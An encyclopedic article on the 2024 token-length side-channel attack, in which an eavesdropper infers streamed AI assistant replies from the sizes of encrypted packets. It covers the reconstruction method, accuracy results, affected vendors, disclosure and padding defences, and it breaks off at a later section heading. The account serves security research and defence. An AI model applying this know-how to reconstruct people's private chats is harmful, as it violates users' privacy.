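# The token-length side-channel attack on encrypted AI assistant replies (Ben-Gurion University, 2024)

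## How encrypted replies gave away the length of each word

The token-length side-channel attack is a way to work out what an AI assistant has written to someone without breaking the encryption. Assistants such as ChatGPT sent their replies roughly a word at a time, and the size of each encrypted message showed how many characters the word had. An eavesdropper who recorded the sizes had a list of word lengths and could often guess the text from it. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues described the leak in *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024) and tested it on services from OpenAI and Microsoft. In their main test, they correctly identified the topic of a reply's opening sentence about 53% of the time and reconstructed that sentence very closely 27% of the time.

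Roy Weiss, Daniel Ayzenshteyn, Guy Amit and Yisroel Mirsky of the Offensive AI Research Lab at Ben-Gurion University in Israel made the attack public in March 2024. They presented their final paper at the USENIX Security Symposium in Philadelphia that August. A side channel leaks information through a system's observable behaviour, such as the size or timing of its messages, while the content itself stays secret.

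### Tokens and streaming

A language model produces text in units called tokens. A token is usually a word and the space before it, but it can also be a fragment of a word or a punctuation mark. "Tokenize", for example, may be split into "token" and "ize", and a full stop is normally its own token. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and a program, the tokenizer, that splits text into them. The big companies make their tokenizers public because developers who build on the models need them, so anyone can see how a given sentence would be split.

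The model generates these tokens strictly in order. To pick the *i*-th token of a reply it computes a probability for every candidate, given the prompt *P* and everything it has produced so far:

p(rᵢ | P, r₁, r₂, …, rᵢ₋₁)

It then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. With a large model, this is slow enough that a user would notice the wait for a full answer. Most providers therefore stream the reply. The server sends each token as soon as the model generates it, and the user watches the text grow.

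Streaming makes the attack possible by splitting the reply into hundreds of small messages, each with its own size. If the server instead sent the complete reply in one piece, an observer would learn only roughly how long it was.

### What encryption leaves visible

Web traffic normally travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a server. TLS scrambles the content of a message but does very little to its size. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, a later Microsoft paper on a related attack, write the relationship as

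size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original message, the ciphertext is its encrypted form and C is a small constant. Add three characters to the message and the encrypted version grows by three bytes.

McDonald and Bar Or stress that this is not a flaw in the cryptography. The current TLS specification, Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026), states that "TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits", and adds that either end of a connection can pad its messages to obscure their length. Harsha, Morton and colleagues (2020), in *Bicycle Attacks Considered Harmful*, quote an earlier warning from the TLS 1.2 specification, which tells application designers to take their own precautions wherever length is sensitive.

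How exact the leak is depends on the cipher. Some ciphers encrypt in fixed blocks of, for example, 16 bytes and round every message up to a whole number of blocks, which would make a four-letter word harder to tell from a six-letter one. The most widely used ciphers on the web today don't round up. Harsha and colleagues cite a survey in which one such family, AES-GCM, accounted for roughly 80% of TLS connections by April 2018. They note that these ciphers match output length to input length by design, so that a two-byte message doesn't grow to 16 bytes. They saw the same match in traffic over QUIC, a newer transport protocol that ChatGPT's website was using when Weiss and colleagues examined it.

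### From message sizes to token lengths

A reply is a sequence of tokens R = [r₁, r₂, …, rₙ]. Its token-length sequence is T = [t₁, t₂, …, tₙ], where tᵢ = |rᵢ| is the number of characters in token rᵢ, including any leading space. The token-length side channel exists whenever an observer can recover T from the sizes of the encrypted messages that carry R.

The calculation depends on how the server packs its messages, and Weiss and colleagues found two formats. In the first, every message repeats the whole reply so far and adds the newest token at the end. The length of that token is then the difference between one message and the one before it:

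tᵢ = |mᵢ| − |mᵢ₋₁|

The size of any fixed information the server attaches to each message cancels out in the subtraction. The first message has no predecessor, so the observer has to subtract the fixed part directly. The researchers ran the full attack on four OpenAI and Microsoft services, all of which used this format.

In the second format each token travels alone, and its length is the size of the packet minus a fixed overhead *h*:

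tᵢ = |packetᵢ| − h

In the paper's running example, a user asks an assistant about a rash, and the reply begins "I need more details about your rash." The table shows what an observer would see in either format, with a raised dot marking each leading space.

| Token | Length | Message size, text repeated | Message size, token alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | h + 1 | h + 1 |
| ·need | 5 | h + 6 | h + 5 |
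| ·more | 5 | h + 11 | h + 5 |
| ·details | 8 | h + 19 | h + 8 |
| ·about | 6 | h + 25 | h + 6 |
| ·your | 5 | h + 30 | h + 5 |
| ·rash | 5 | h + 35 | h + 5 |
| . | 1 | h + 36 | h + 1 |

Either way the observer ends up with 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from real traffic. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that also hosts language models, asked a model on its own platform to say something about Portugal and recorded the encrypted response. The first packet was 95 bytes long and carried the token "Port". The second was 93 bytes long and carried "ug". Subtracting the four characters of "Port" and the two of "ug" leaves the same overhead, *h*, of 91 bytes in both packets. Even an observer who did not know *h* could tell that the second token was two characters shorter than the first.

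Captured traffic includes packets unrelated to the reply, and a message that repeats a long text can be too large for one packet, so the protocol splits it. Weiss and colleagues had to filter out the unrelated packets and rejoin the split messages before the subtraction gave sensible numbers. They could do both without decrypting anything.

### Who could listen, and to what

The eavesdropper in this attack passively records packets from somewhere they are visible. This could be the user's Wi-Fi or office network, or any point on the route between the user and the server, such as an internet service provider. The eavesdropper doesn't need to alter the traffic, get into the user's device or have inside access at the AI company. McDonald and Bar Or, who assume the same kind of observer, also include government agencies as possible eavesdroppers.

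According to Cloudflare, the attack requires only that the assistant stream its reply and that someone can capture the traffic. Weiss and colleagues also assumed that the server added no padding (extra characters that disguise a message's true size) and that the conversation was in English. The first assumption was realistic in early 2024, when most of the vendors they examined did not pad, compress or encode their text before encrypting it. The second matters only for guessing the words, since message sizes vary with the length of the text in any language. Studying the assistant's earlier replies, which anyone can get from public datasets or by opening an account, also helps the eavesdropper, but the researchers did not treat this as a requirement.

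The paper's subtitle, "A Remote Keylogging Attack on AI Assistants", is misleading, because a keylogger records what a person types and this attack recovers what the assistant writes back. The prompt usually leaves the user's machine as one encrypted message, so its size could reveal at most the length of the question. The eavesdropper learns about the prompt's content only through the reply, either by inferring it from the general meaning or because the assistant restates the question before answering. In the rash example, the user had asked "I have a rash, is it contagious?" The opening of the reply reveals the rash but not the worry about contagion.

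### Earlier attacks on encrypted traffic

An older paper helps explain the title's wording. Monaco (2019), in *What Are You Searching For?*, described an actual keylogging attack on search engines. When a search box has autocomplete, the browser sends a new request after nearly every key, and each request contains the query so far. Monaco used the gaps between requests to estimate which keys the person had pressed, because people type some pairs of letters faster than others. Weiss and colleagues describe the method as based on keystroke timing, but Monaco also used two clues from message size. A space takes up more room in a web address than a letter does, which showed where words ended, and the way browsers compress requests ruled out some words. With all three clues, the attack produced 50 guesses per query, which included the right query up to 15% of the time on Google and Baidu.

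Monaco had already used the first of the two formulas above, subtracting each request's size from the next. But those were autocomplete requests, which grow by one character at a time and follow the rhythm of a person's typing. An assistant's reply grows by whole tokens and has no typing rhythm, so Weiss and colleagues had no information about individual letters.

The bicycle attack is the closest precursor of the second formula. The security researcher Guido Vranken discovered it, according to The Register's *How long is your password?* (2016), and its name comes from the observation that a gift-wrapped bicycle still looks like a bicycle. An eavesdropper takes the size of the encrypted packet that carries a login and subtracts the known size of everything else in it, which leaves the length of the password. Harsha and colleagues later found that at least 84 of the 100 most popular websites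 were exposed to this. In their model, an attacker with modest resources cracked 2.8% of accounts without knowing the password lengths and 5.8% with them. Sending short secrets without padding was therefore widespread and documented well before chatbots did it. A streamed chatbot reply reveals a length for nearly every word, rather than the single length revealed by a login.

The CRIME attack of 2012 also read secrets from message sizes, but the attacker had to influence what the victim sent. The target was usually a cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a user logged in to a website. *Some thoughts on the CRIME attack* (nickm, 2012), a post on the Tor Project's blog, explains that the attacker makes the victim's browser send requests containing both the secret cookie and text the attacker chose. At the time, TLS could compress data before encrypting it, and compression shortens repeated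 text. When the attacker's text matched part of the cookie, the request was slightly smaller, so the attacker knew the guess was right and could move on to the next character.

Cloudflare pointed out in its own assessment that someone eavesdropping on an AI assistant has nothing to check a reconstruction against, so a nearly perfect sentence and one in which only the conjunctions are correct look equally plausible to the eavesdropper.

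### Why the lengths don't settle the text

In the rash example, the researchers' reconstruction read "I need some details about your rash", where the assistant had written "more details". "Some" and "more" are the same length and fit the sentence equally well, so there was no way to tell from the traffic which was right. The error is harmless here, but it would matter much more if the uncertain word were the name of an illness.

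The number of candidates also grows very quickly. Weiss and colleagues give the example "She has a ___ and a ___", where the eavesdropper knows everything except two nouns, one with four letters and one with five. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so at least 880 × 905 = 796,400 grammatical sentences produce exactly the same message sizes. (The paper gives the product as 795,600, a multiplication error.) A real reply can run to hundreds of words, and the eavesdropper starts out knowing none of them. To choose among the candidates, the eavesdropper needs some sense of which sentences an assistant is likely to write, so Weiss and colleagues trained their own language model.

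## Rebuilding the text and measuring what was exposed

Weiss and colleagues treated guessing the text as a translation problem. Their model takes a list of token lengths as if it were text in a foreign language and produces an English sentence. It works on roughly one sentence at a time, so the eavesdropper first has to find where the sentences end.

### Splitting the lengths into sentences

Punctuation helps here because a 1 in the sequence is almost always a punctuation mark. A full stop or comma normally has no space before it, so its length is 1, while even the shortest word, "a", has a leading space and a length of 2. The few exceptions include the "I" that opens the rash reply and the digits in a numbered list.

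The lengths don't show whether a mark is a comma or a full stop, so the researchers used a rough rule. They cut the sequence at every length of 1, then joined any piece with fewer than 10 tokens (about seven words) to the piece after it. They also added special cases for common patterns such as the start of a numbered list. The result is a series of segments T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each roughly a sentence long. The rule, applied strictly, would join the eight tokens of "I need more details about your rash." to the start of the next sentence, but Weiss and colleagues keep the two apart in their illustrations.

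### Translating lengths into words

The researchers started from T5, a language model that Google had trained on translation and similar tasks. They added a symbol to its vocabulary for each token length, so that "_5" means "a token of five characters". They then trained it on sequences of token lengths, each paired with its sentence. Such pairs are easy to make because anyone who has the text of a reply can count the characters in each token.

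The replies came from UltraChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that Weiss and colleagues attribute to GPT-4. They took the first reply from each of about 570,000 general-interest conversations and set aside 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

They trained two models because assistants tend to open their replies in a distinctive way. The first model handles only the opening segment and estimates

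p(R₀ | T₀)

where R₀ is the text of that segment. The second handles every later segment and also receives the sentence before it:

p(Rᵢ | Tᵢ, Rᵢ₋₁)

If one sentence explains how to apply an itch cream, the next may well explain how often to use it. In training, the second model received the true previous sentence, but an eavesdropper has only the reconstructed one, so a badly reconstructed first sentence can cause errors in the sentences that follow.

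The models choose words partly at random and produce a different sentence on each run, so the researchers ran them several times on each segment and kept the candidate the model assigned the highest probability. To test this ranking, they compared the top-ranked candidate with whichever of the top candidates, up to ten, best matched the true text. The top-ranked candidate was not always the best one, but the loss was small.

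Weiss and colleagues found that their model sometimes departed from the observed token lengths to keep a sentence grammatical and on topic. The procedure does not force the output to match those lengths exactly.

### Why it helps to know the assistant's style

In cryptography, the attacker in a known-plaintext attack breaks encrypted messages by using others whose content they already know. Weiss and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an eavesdropper who knows none of the victim's reply but can collect thousands of other replies from the same assistant and train a model on them.

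The text can be rebuilt because the assistants reused stock phrases. Answers about current events often began "As an AI language model", and answers to recipe requests began "Certainly! Here's a simple and classic recipe for". A model that has learned these phrases can recognize them from their sequence of token lengths, which leaves far fewer words to guess. The model was also good at reconstructing lists and distinctive phrases such as "Yellowstone National Park".

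Even a stock opening can expose private information, because it often restates the question. For example, the researchers perfectly reconstructed the opening "The most common signs and symptoms of depression in young adults include:". The model also reconstructed, word for word, a sentence about the effect of Greece's economic crisis on small businesses in Athens, a subject that the researchers say was absent from the training data.

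### What counted as a success

A reconstruction can reveal a topic without getting every word right, so the researchers needed a measure of meaning. They used a separate model to turn the original sentence and the reconstruction into lists of numbers, *u* and *v*, that represent what each sentence is about. The similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

φ = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A score of 1 indicates the same meaning, and unrelated sentences score much lower. The attack success rate is the share of test items with a score above 0.5.

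The 0.5 threshold was based on a survey. Weiss and colleagues took 50 pairs of sentences with scores spread between 0.3 and 1 and asked 100 people, recruited online, whether the reconstruction revealed the content or topic of the original "in any way". Most participants thought it did when the score was above roughly 0.5. Weiss and colleagues had already used the same threshold in their March 2024 preprint, based only on their own observation.

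"In any way" is a low bar. These are some of the examples that the researchers published across the two versions:

| What the assistant wrote about | What the reconstruction was about | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Legal considerations for couples in a divorce | Legal considerations for someone in a divorce | 0.92 |
| Walmart, founded by Sam Walton in 1962 | Walmart, founded in the summer of 1904 | 0.81 |
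| The pandemic and tourism in the Caribbean | The pandemic and tourism in San Francisco | 0.78 |
| Alcohol and liver function | Alcohol and sleep patterns | 0.66 |
| The diet of pigs | The diet of crocodiles | 0.58 |
| Foods for mental focus and productivity | Foods for weight loss and inflammation | 0.53 |
| How team leaders balance competing needs | How film studios balance competing needs | 0.44 |
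| Cider in Normandy | Coral bleaching | 0.12 |

Only the last two count as failures. Whether the others are breaches of privacy depends on what the user wanted to hide. Someone who reads "weight loss and inflammation" learns that the user asked about food and health, but will probably draw a false conclusion about why. The liver example is worse, because it omits the detail an employer or insurer would care about. Kaspersky's *How hackers can read your chats with ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot* makes a similar criticism and adds that the method is unlikely to recover names, dates or addresses reliably. The Walmart example, with its wrong date and missing founder, supports this.

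The threshold also means less when all the conversations are alike. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reused it for a later attack on medical and legal chats, where sample replies merely retrieved as similar already averaged about 0.86 and 0.84. UltraChat covers a much wider range of subjects, so a reply is less likely to pass by accident. Still, Weiss and colleagues don't report how often a typical assistant opening, picked without looking at the lengths, would have passed. That figure would have shown how much of the success came from the side channel rather than the assistant's habitual phrasing.

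### Results on 10,000 replies

All the study's accuracy figures concern services and models from early 2024. In the main test, the researchers computed the exact token lengths of the 10,000 test replies and gave those to their models, rather than using captured traffic. This is the best case for an eavesdropper.

| Version | Text considered | Score above 0.5 | Score above 0.9 | Character-perfect |
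|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | Opening segment | 52.8% | 27.1% | 12.9% |
| Final | First two segments | 44.8% | 20.0% | 6.5% |
| Final | First five segments | 38.5% | 13.9% | 2.7% |
| Final | Whole reply | 38.0% | 8.8% | 1.1% |
| Preprint | Opening segment | 54.5% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Preprint | Whole reply | 38.0% | 5.5% | 0.3% |

The attack accurately reconstructed 27% of the opening segments of an assistant's replies and 8.8% of whole replies, which averaged between 12 and 13 sentences. The abstract of the final paper describes the 27% as a share of "responses".

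Openings did better because they contain more of the assistant's stock phrases. Weiss and colleagues also found that when an opening scored above 0.6, the whole reply would pass. The share of replies that pass levels off at about 38% after the first few segments, while the share of near-exact reconstructions keeps falling, because the general subject is easier to preserve over a long reply than the wording.

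In one of the paper's longer examples, the assistant had written six numbered tips on self-compassion, and the reconstruction scored 0.93. The reconstruction has the right opening and most of the right headings, but its items are numbered 1, 4, 4, 3, 5, 6. Every digit is one character long, so the lengths don't reveal which digit was written, and the same would apply to the digits in a dose or a price.

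### The preprint's 29%

Early press coverage relied on the preprint, and some of it overstated the result. PC Perspective's *AI Assistants, Apart From Google Gemini, Are Spilling Your Secrets* (2024) reported that the researchers could extract "the entirety of the message 29% of the time". Candid.Technology's *Majority of generative AIs are bugged* described the result as "29% perfect word accuracy".

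Both are wrong, because the 29% was the share of opening segments that scored above 0.9, and a segment can score that high with wrong words in it, as the divorce example shows. In the preprint, only 13.8% of openings and 0.27% of entire replies, about 27 of the 10,000, were character-perfect. The mistake is understandable, since the researchers also used the word "responses" in that abstract.

Between the two versions, the results for openings fell slightly and the near-exact results for whole replies improved. In the final paper, the researchers also described a new precaution, which was to remove any test prompt that contained all the same words as a training prompt or shared at least its first eight words with one. Without such a filter, a model can score well by repeating answers from its training data. Weiss and colleagues don't say how much of the change in the results was due to the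 filter. Their results on live traffic are identical to two decimal places in both versions, and they don't say whether they repeated those tests.

### What the results depended on

Training data made the largest difference. When the researchers trained the same kind of model on C4, a large collection of ordinary web text, only 5% of openings passed the threshold. An eavesdropper without samples of the assistant's writing could therefore still learn something, but about a tenth as often as one who had them.

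The researchers also asked GPT-4 to reconstruct the text from the token lengths, giving it an explanation and a worked example, and it succeeded 0.07% of the time. GPT-4 might have done better with a clearer prompt. The published prompt describes each number as the length of a word, but the numbers in its example include the leading spaces, so "allergies" appears as 10 when it has nine letters. The researchers also tried an existing T5 model without the special training, which chose the most likely token of the right length at each step. It too did much worse than their own model.

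The success rate on openings fell from 53% to 28% when the replies covered unfamiliar subjects. To test this, Weiss and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo a large sample of UltraChat, asked it for questions on other topics, and collected its answers. They point out that an eavesdropper interested in a particular subject would do better to include it in the training data.

Real traffic added further problems, because the services did not always send one token per message. The researchers trained separate versions of their model to cope with this and tested them on opening segments from four services:

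| Service | Success rate, no occasional grouping | Success rate, with occasional grouping |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT marketplace | 53.0% | 50.3% |
| Microsoft Copilot, in browser | 40.9% | 30.2% |
| ChatGPT, in browser | 38.2% | 35.6% |
| OpenAI's API | 17.7% | 17.7% |

ChatGPT sometimes combined tokens, usually the first two of a reply, when its servers were busy during the day. Copilot attached information of varying length to the start of its replies, which hid the lengths of the first two tokens. In both cases, the researchers could still identify the topic of many openings, but they reconstructed fewer of them exactly. On Copilot, they got every character right in at most 0.5% of openings.

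OpenAI's API, which developers use to build on its models, always sent tokens in pairs. In the rash example, an observer would see 6, 13, 11, 6 instead of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1. The 13 could be a five-character token followed by an eight-character one, a six followed by a seven, or another combination. The final full stop is also combined with "rash", so the observer loses a clue about where the sentence ends. With paired tokens, the attack had a success rate of 17.7%, and 5.1% of openings scored above 0.9.

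The researchers tested the attack only on English. Kaspersky expects it to work less well on other languages, because the tokenizers of the time cut them into shorter pieces. It estimated that tokens were 1.5 to 2 times shorter in other Germanic and Romance languages than in English, and 2.5 times shorter in Russian, where it thought the attack would probably be useless. The prediction is reasonable, but Kaspersky offers no experiment to support it.

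### Cloudflare's objections

Cloudflare's engineers reproduced the examples in a notebook of test code that the researchers gave them. When they tried other replies and other language models, they found that the accuracy "varied immensely". They published no figures, so it's hard to know how low the accuracy fell, but the finding fits the researchers' own results on unfamiliar topics. Cloudflare still concluded that the risks were "not negligible" and changed its products.

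The confidence ranking is at best a partial answer to the company's other objection, that an eavesdropper can't check a reconstruction against the truth. The ranking picks the most likely of several candidates for one segment, and the researchers showed that it does this fairly well. But the most likely candidate can still be wrong, and they did not test whether a high probability separates good reconstructions from bad ones across different replies. An eavesdropper who knows the published success rates can expect about half the openings to be roughly on topic without knowing which half. That uncertainty matters less to an eavesdropper scanning many conversations for leads than to one who wants to know what a particular person was told.

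The Copilot results are relevant to the complaint that accuracy varies between models. Weiss and colleagues trained their models only on replies they attribute to GPT-4, yet the models worked on Copilot 30% to 41% of the time. They take this as evidence that the attack transfers between assistants. In comments quoted by Candid.Technology, the researchers also suggested that others could share a finished tool and use it on other services "with no additional effort".

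The Copilot test shows transfer only between two products built on the same model, since Copilot was running on GPT-4, according to the researchers' survey of services. The test also required a version of the attack model adapted to Copilot's missing first tokens. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *USENIX Security ’24 Artifact Appendix*, advise anyone who applies the work to other services or topics to fine-tune the model or train a new one on the relevant data. Their released code takes token lengths as input and leaves users to extract them from the traffic, because each vendor formats its messages differently and changes the format regularly.

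## Which services were affected and what they changed

Weiss and colleagues examined the traffic of 15 AI services to see which revealed token lengths. They marked ten as vulnerable and three as "maybe", and left two unmarked. Their preprint also lists Cloudflare's Workers AI as vulnerable, but they left it out of the final paper.

| Marking | Company | Service | What it was |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | OpenAI | ChatGPT | Chatbot |
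| Vulnerable | OpenAI | GPT marketplace | Customized versions of ChatGPT |
| Vulnerable | OpenAI | API | Access to the models for developers |
| Vulnerable | Microsoft | Copilot | Chatbot |
| Vulnerable | Anthropic | Claude | Chatbot |
| Vulnerable | Writesonic | Chatsonic | Chatbot |
| Vulnerable | Notion | AI Copilot | Assistant in a note-taking app |
| Vulnerable | ClickUp | AI Brain | Assistant in a project-management app |
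| Vulnerable | TextCortex | TextCortex AI | Writing assistant |
| Vulnerable | CKSource | CKEditor | Text editor for websites |
| Vulnerable (preprint only) | Cloudflare | Workers AI | Platform for running AI models |
| Maybe | Quora | Poe | App offering several companies' chatbots |
| Maybe | Perplexity AI | Perplexity | AI search engine |
| Maybe | CopyAI | CopyAI | Marketing and writing tool |
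| Not marked | Google | Bard | Chatbot, later renamed Gemini |
| Not marked | GitHub | Copilot | Programming assistant |

The researchers tested only the OpenAI and Microsoft services for how much of a reply an eavesdropper could rebuild. They don't explain why they were unsure about Poe, Perplexity and CopyAI.

The leak depends on how a company sends its text, not on which model writes it. GitHub Copilot ran on GPT-4, as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot did, but the researchers did not mark it as vulnerable. TechRadar's *More security flaws found in popular AI chatbots* reported that the attack worked on every assistant except Google Gemini. That claim does not account for GitHub Copilot or the three uncertain cases.

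### Why Google's chatbot escaped

Weiss and colleagues do not explain why Google was not affected. They recorded the message format and token grouping of the other services but left those entries blank for Bard and GitHub Copilot. Kaspersky's explanation, which covers only Google, is that Gemini did not send its tokens one after another as most chatbots did.

Later measurements fit that explanation. In 2025, McDonald and Bar Or estimated that Google's API sent about 18 tokens per message for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 55 for two versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash. Replies in the 2024 study averaged 17.5 tokens per sentence, so a 55-token message would hold about three sentences, and an eavesdropper would see only their combined length.

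McDonald and Bar Or think Google and other companies probably group tokens to send fewer messages or update the screen less often, rather than for security. If so, Google's users were protected by accident. But these figures come from the API more than a year later, and Google may have delivered Bard's replies differently in early 2024.

### Telling the companies

The researchers contacted the vendors around 1 February 2024, when they submitted their paper. They used bug bounty programs, which reward outsiders for reporting security flaws, or other confidential channels. Several companies asked how to fix the problem, and the researchers checked whether those companies' defences worked. OpenAI, Cloudflare and Quora paid bounties, while Microsoft and Notion gave the researchers recognition through their programs. On 14 March the researchers made the attack public through the technology news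 site Ars Technica, and Cloudflare published its own account in coordination with them.

In the final paper, Weiss and colleagues write that the companies acknowledged the problem and patched their systems within the first month. A footnote lists Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic as exceptions. The researchers messaged them repeatedly for six weeks and got no answer. That is the whole period between 1 February and 14 March, so the researchers published the attack without knowing whether those four had done anything about it. Their statement that they first confirmed "with the vendors that their systems were protected" can therefore apply only to the companies that replied.

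The researchers' statements in March were more cautious about the fixes. In the preprint, Weiss and colleagues wrote only that they were "in dialogue" with the vendors to help secure their systems. Yisroel Mirsky, who heads the lab, told Ars Technica, "Currently, anybody can read private chats sent from ChatGPT and other services." TechRadar quoted the remark in an article that also reported that OpenAI and Cloudflare had adopted padding. Mirsky may have been speaking before OpenAI made its change, or describing what the researchers had originally found. In April, Kaspersky also named only OpenAI and Cloudflare as having added padding, and it expected other developers to follow.

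Cloudflare documented its fix publicly, and two outlets reported OpenAI's within weeks. The evidence for fixes at Microsoft, Notion, Quora and the smaller companies that replied comes mainly from the researchers. They tested some of the defences, so they were in a good position to know, but they don't say which ones they tested or what each company changed.

### Three ways to hide the lengths

Weiss and colleagues suggested three countermeasures. The first is to add a random amount of padding to each message. This doesn't slow the text's appearance on the user's screen, but the company has to send more data. The extra amount is small for one reply, but the researchers note that it could be a concern for services operating at scale.

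Another option is to group several tokens in each message, which had already weakened the attack on OpenAI's API. The server has to wait for a group to fill before sending it, so the text arrives in bursts. Larger groups hide more information but make the bursts more noticeable.

The most thorough of the three is to send the whole reply at once, which leaves only its total size visible but makes the user wait until the model has finished writing. This also seems to need less bandwidth, not more as Weiss and colleagues say, because a single message has less overhead than hundreds of small ones. The saving is even larger for services that repeat the whole reply so far in every message.

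### Cloudflare's random padding

Cloudflare chose to add padding. Workers AI, its platform for running AI models, streams each token inside a JSON object, a piece of structured text made up of labelled fields. The "response" field holds the token. In *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*, Cloudflare explains that it added a second field, "p" for padding, containing a string of random length.

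The company published a sample of the new output, in which a model writes about Portugal. The table shows the number of characters in each token and its padding, with a raised dot marking a leading space. The rest of the object is the same size every time, so the combined length of the token and padding determines the size an eavesdropper sees.

| Token | Token length | Padding length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
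| portugal | 8 | 37 | 45 |
| ·is | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| ·a | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| ·southern | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| ·European | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| ·country | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| ·located | 8 | 35 | 43 |

The message carrying "southern" is now the smallest, even though "southern" is one of the two longest tokens. The part that varies is nearly three times as large in the message carrying "a" as in the one carrying "southern". The padding in the sample is the alphabet and the digits in order, repeated or cut off at a random point. Its content doesn't matter because the encryption hides it.

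Cloudflare's customers did not have to change their software to handle the added field, because it still reads the "response" field and can ignore the new one. Users see no change in the text. Cloudflare said it had seen no malicious use of the attack, only the researchers' testing.

Cloudflare added the same padding to AI Gateway, a service that relays traffic between an application and the developer's chosen AI provider. This let developers pad replies from a provider that had not yet fixed the leak. Cloudflare recommended the gateway to customers who were unsure whether their provider had done so.

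An AI provider's padding protects only the messages that the provider itself sends. Many applications receive a reply on the developer's own server, take out the text and stream it again to the user. Zhang and colleagues found that common tools for building chatbots send the tokens on one at a time without padding. Someone on the user's Wi-Fi could then still work out the token lengths.

### How much one padded message reveals

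The padding works because tokens of different lengths can produce messages of the same size. As a simplified example, suppose a server adds between 0 and 31 characters to each token, with all 32 amounts equally likely. Ignoring the fixed overhead, a 4-character token produces a message of 4 to 35 characters, and an 8-character token produces one of 8 to 39. The two ranges share the 28 sizes from 8 to 35.

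If an eavesdropper knows that the token has either 4 or 8 characters and sees a size in the shared range, the message does nothing to settle which it is, because both tokens produce that size equally often. Only a size of 4 to 7 or 36 to 39 gives the answer away, which happens in 4 cases out of 32. If both lengths were equally likely to begin with, the eavesdropper's best guess would be right in

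1/8 + (7/8 × 1/2) = 9/16

of cases, or about 56% of the time. Without padding it would be right every time, and a coin toss would be right half the time.

Padding also makes it harder to find the ends of sentences. In this example, a full stop produces a size from 1 to 32, while a five-character token such as "·need" produces one from 5 to 36. The ranges share 28 sizes, so an eavesdropper can no longer tell most full stops from such tokens by size.

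The padding in the example averages 15.5 characters per token. Replies in the 2024 study averaged about 220 tokens, so a reply of that length would grow by roughly 3,400 characters, plus the padding field's repeated label.

TechRadar reported that OpenAI and Cloudflare had adopted padding that extends every token to the largest possible packet size. The totals in Cloudflare's own sample vary from 11 to 45, so Cloudflare did not do this. Making every message the same size would hide the token lengths completely but use more data. If the server in the example always padded to 39 characters, a five-character token would need 34 extra characters, more than twice the average with random padding.

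### OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic

OpenAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the leak in 2024. Besides the press reports and the bounty, the evidence that it protected ChatGPT comes from later measurements by outsiders. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that the ChatGPT website grouped and padded its replies, so an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes.

OpenAI seems to have left its API without padding for much longer, although the API was also on the 2024 list of vulnerable services. Zhang and colleagues found that 98% of the API packets they examined still held two tokens, which gives little support to their speculation that OpenAI made the number of tokens per packet less predictable in response to the 2024 attack. McDonald and Bar Or say that OpenAI added random padding to its streamed responses only after they reported their own attack in 2025.

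That padding is now part of the standard format. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Streaming events* lists an "obfuscation" field that evens out the size of streamed messages to defend against "certain side-channel attacks". OpenAI includes it by default, but developers can turn it off. According to OpenAI's Java reference page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, the field adds a small amount of data, and developers can omit it to save bandwidth if they trust the network between their application and OpenAI.

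Microsoft also appears to have made no public statement in 2024 about how it fixed Copilot. In their November 2025 post on Microsoft's security blog, McDonald and Bar Or summarize the 2024 attack without mentioning that it had worked on their own company's chatbot. They say that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, later copied OpenAI's obfuscation field.

Anthropic's response is the hardest to trace. Weiss and colleagues heard nothing from the company before they published, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor McDonald and Bar Or mention any statement from it. Its chatbot had changed by October 2025, since Zhang and colleagues list Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini among those that grouped and padded their replies by then. Anthropic's API was also grouping tokens by that time, with about six per message when McDonald and Bar Or tested Claude 3 Haiku. They suspect this was an ordinary design choice,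 as at Google. Neither paper shows when Anthropic began padding its chatbot's replies or whether it did so because of the 2024 attack.

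## What padding and grouping still leave visible

An eavesdropper needs less information to recognize a conversation's topic than to recover its wording. Rebuilding a sentence requires a length for nearly every word, but a topic may be recognizable because replies about it tend to have a similar length and arrive in a similar rhythm. After the 2024 fixes hid the word lengths, researchers tested whether an eavesdropper could still identify topics.

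### Picking out one topic

The largest test came from Microsoft in November 2025. McDonald and Bar Or reached 28 models through their streaming APIs and tried to pick out conversations about a single subject, the legality of money laundering. They used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about this, such as "Is it illegal to clean dirty money?", and sent each version to each model 100 times, adding extra spaces so that the provider could not reuse a stored answer. For comparison, they sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, once each.

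The researchers recorded the sizes of the encrypted messages in each reply and the time between them, then trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions of the question that were not used in training, so the classifiers could not succeed just by memorizing questions. However, all 100 versions are very close in meaning.

A classifier rates how likely each conversation is to be on the topic, and the eavesdropper decides how high the rating must be before flagging it. Raising this cutoff usually increases precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) but lowers recall (the share of conversations on the topic that are flagged). The study's score is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall for every possible cutoff. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50% in this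 test.

For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. (McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 scored above 98%, but their table shows at most 13.) Message sizes usually revealed far more than timing. With Mistral Large, for example, sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%.

Four of the 17 were OpenAI models accessed through the company's API, which fits Zhang and colleagues' statement that OpenAI had padded only its web chatbot.

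### One conversation in 10,000

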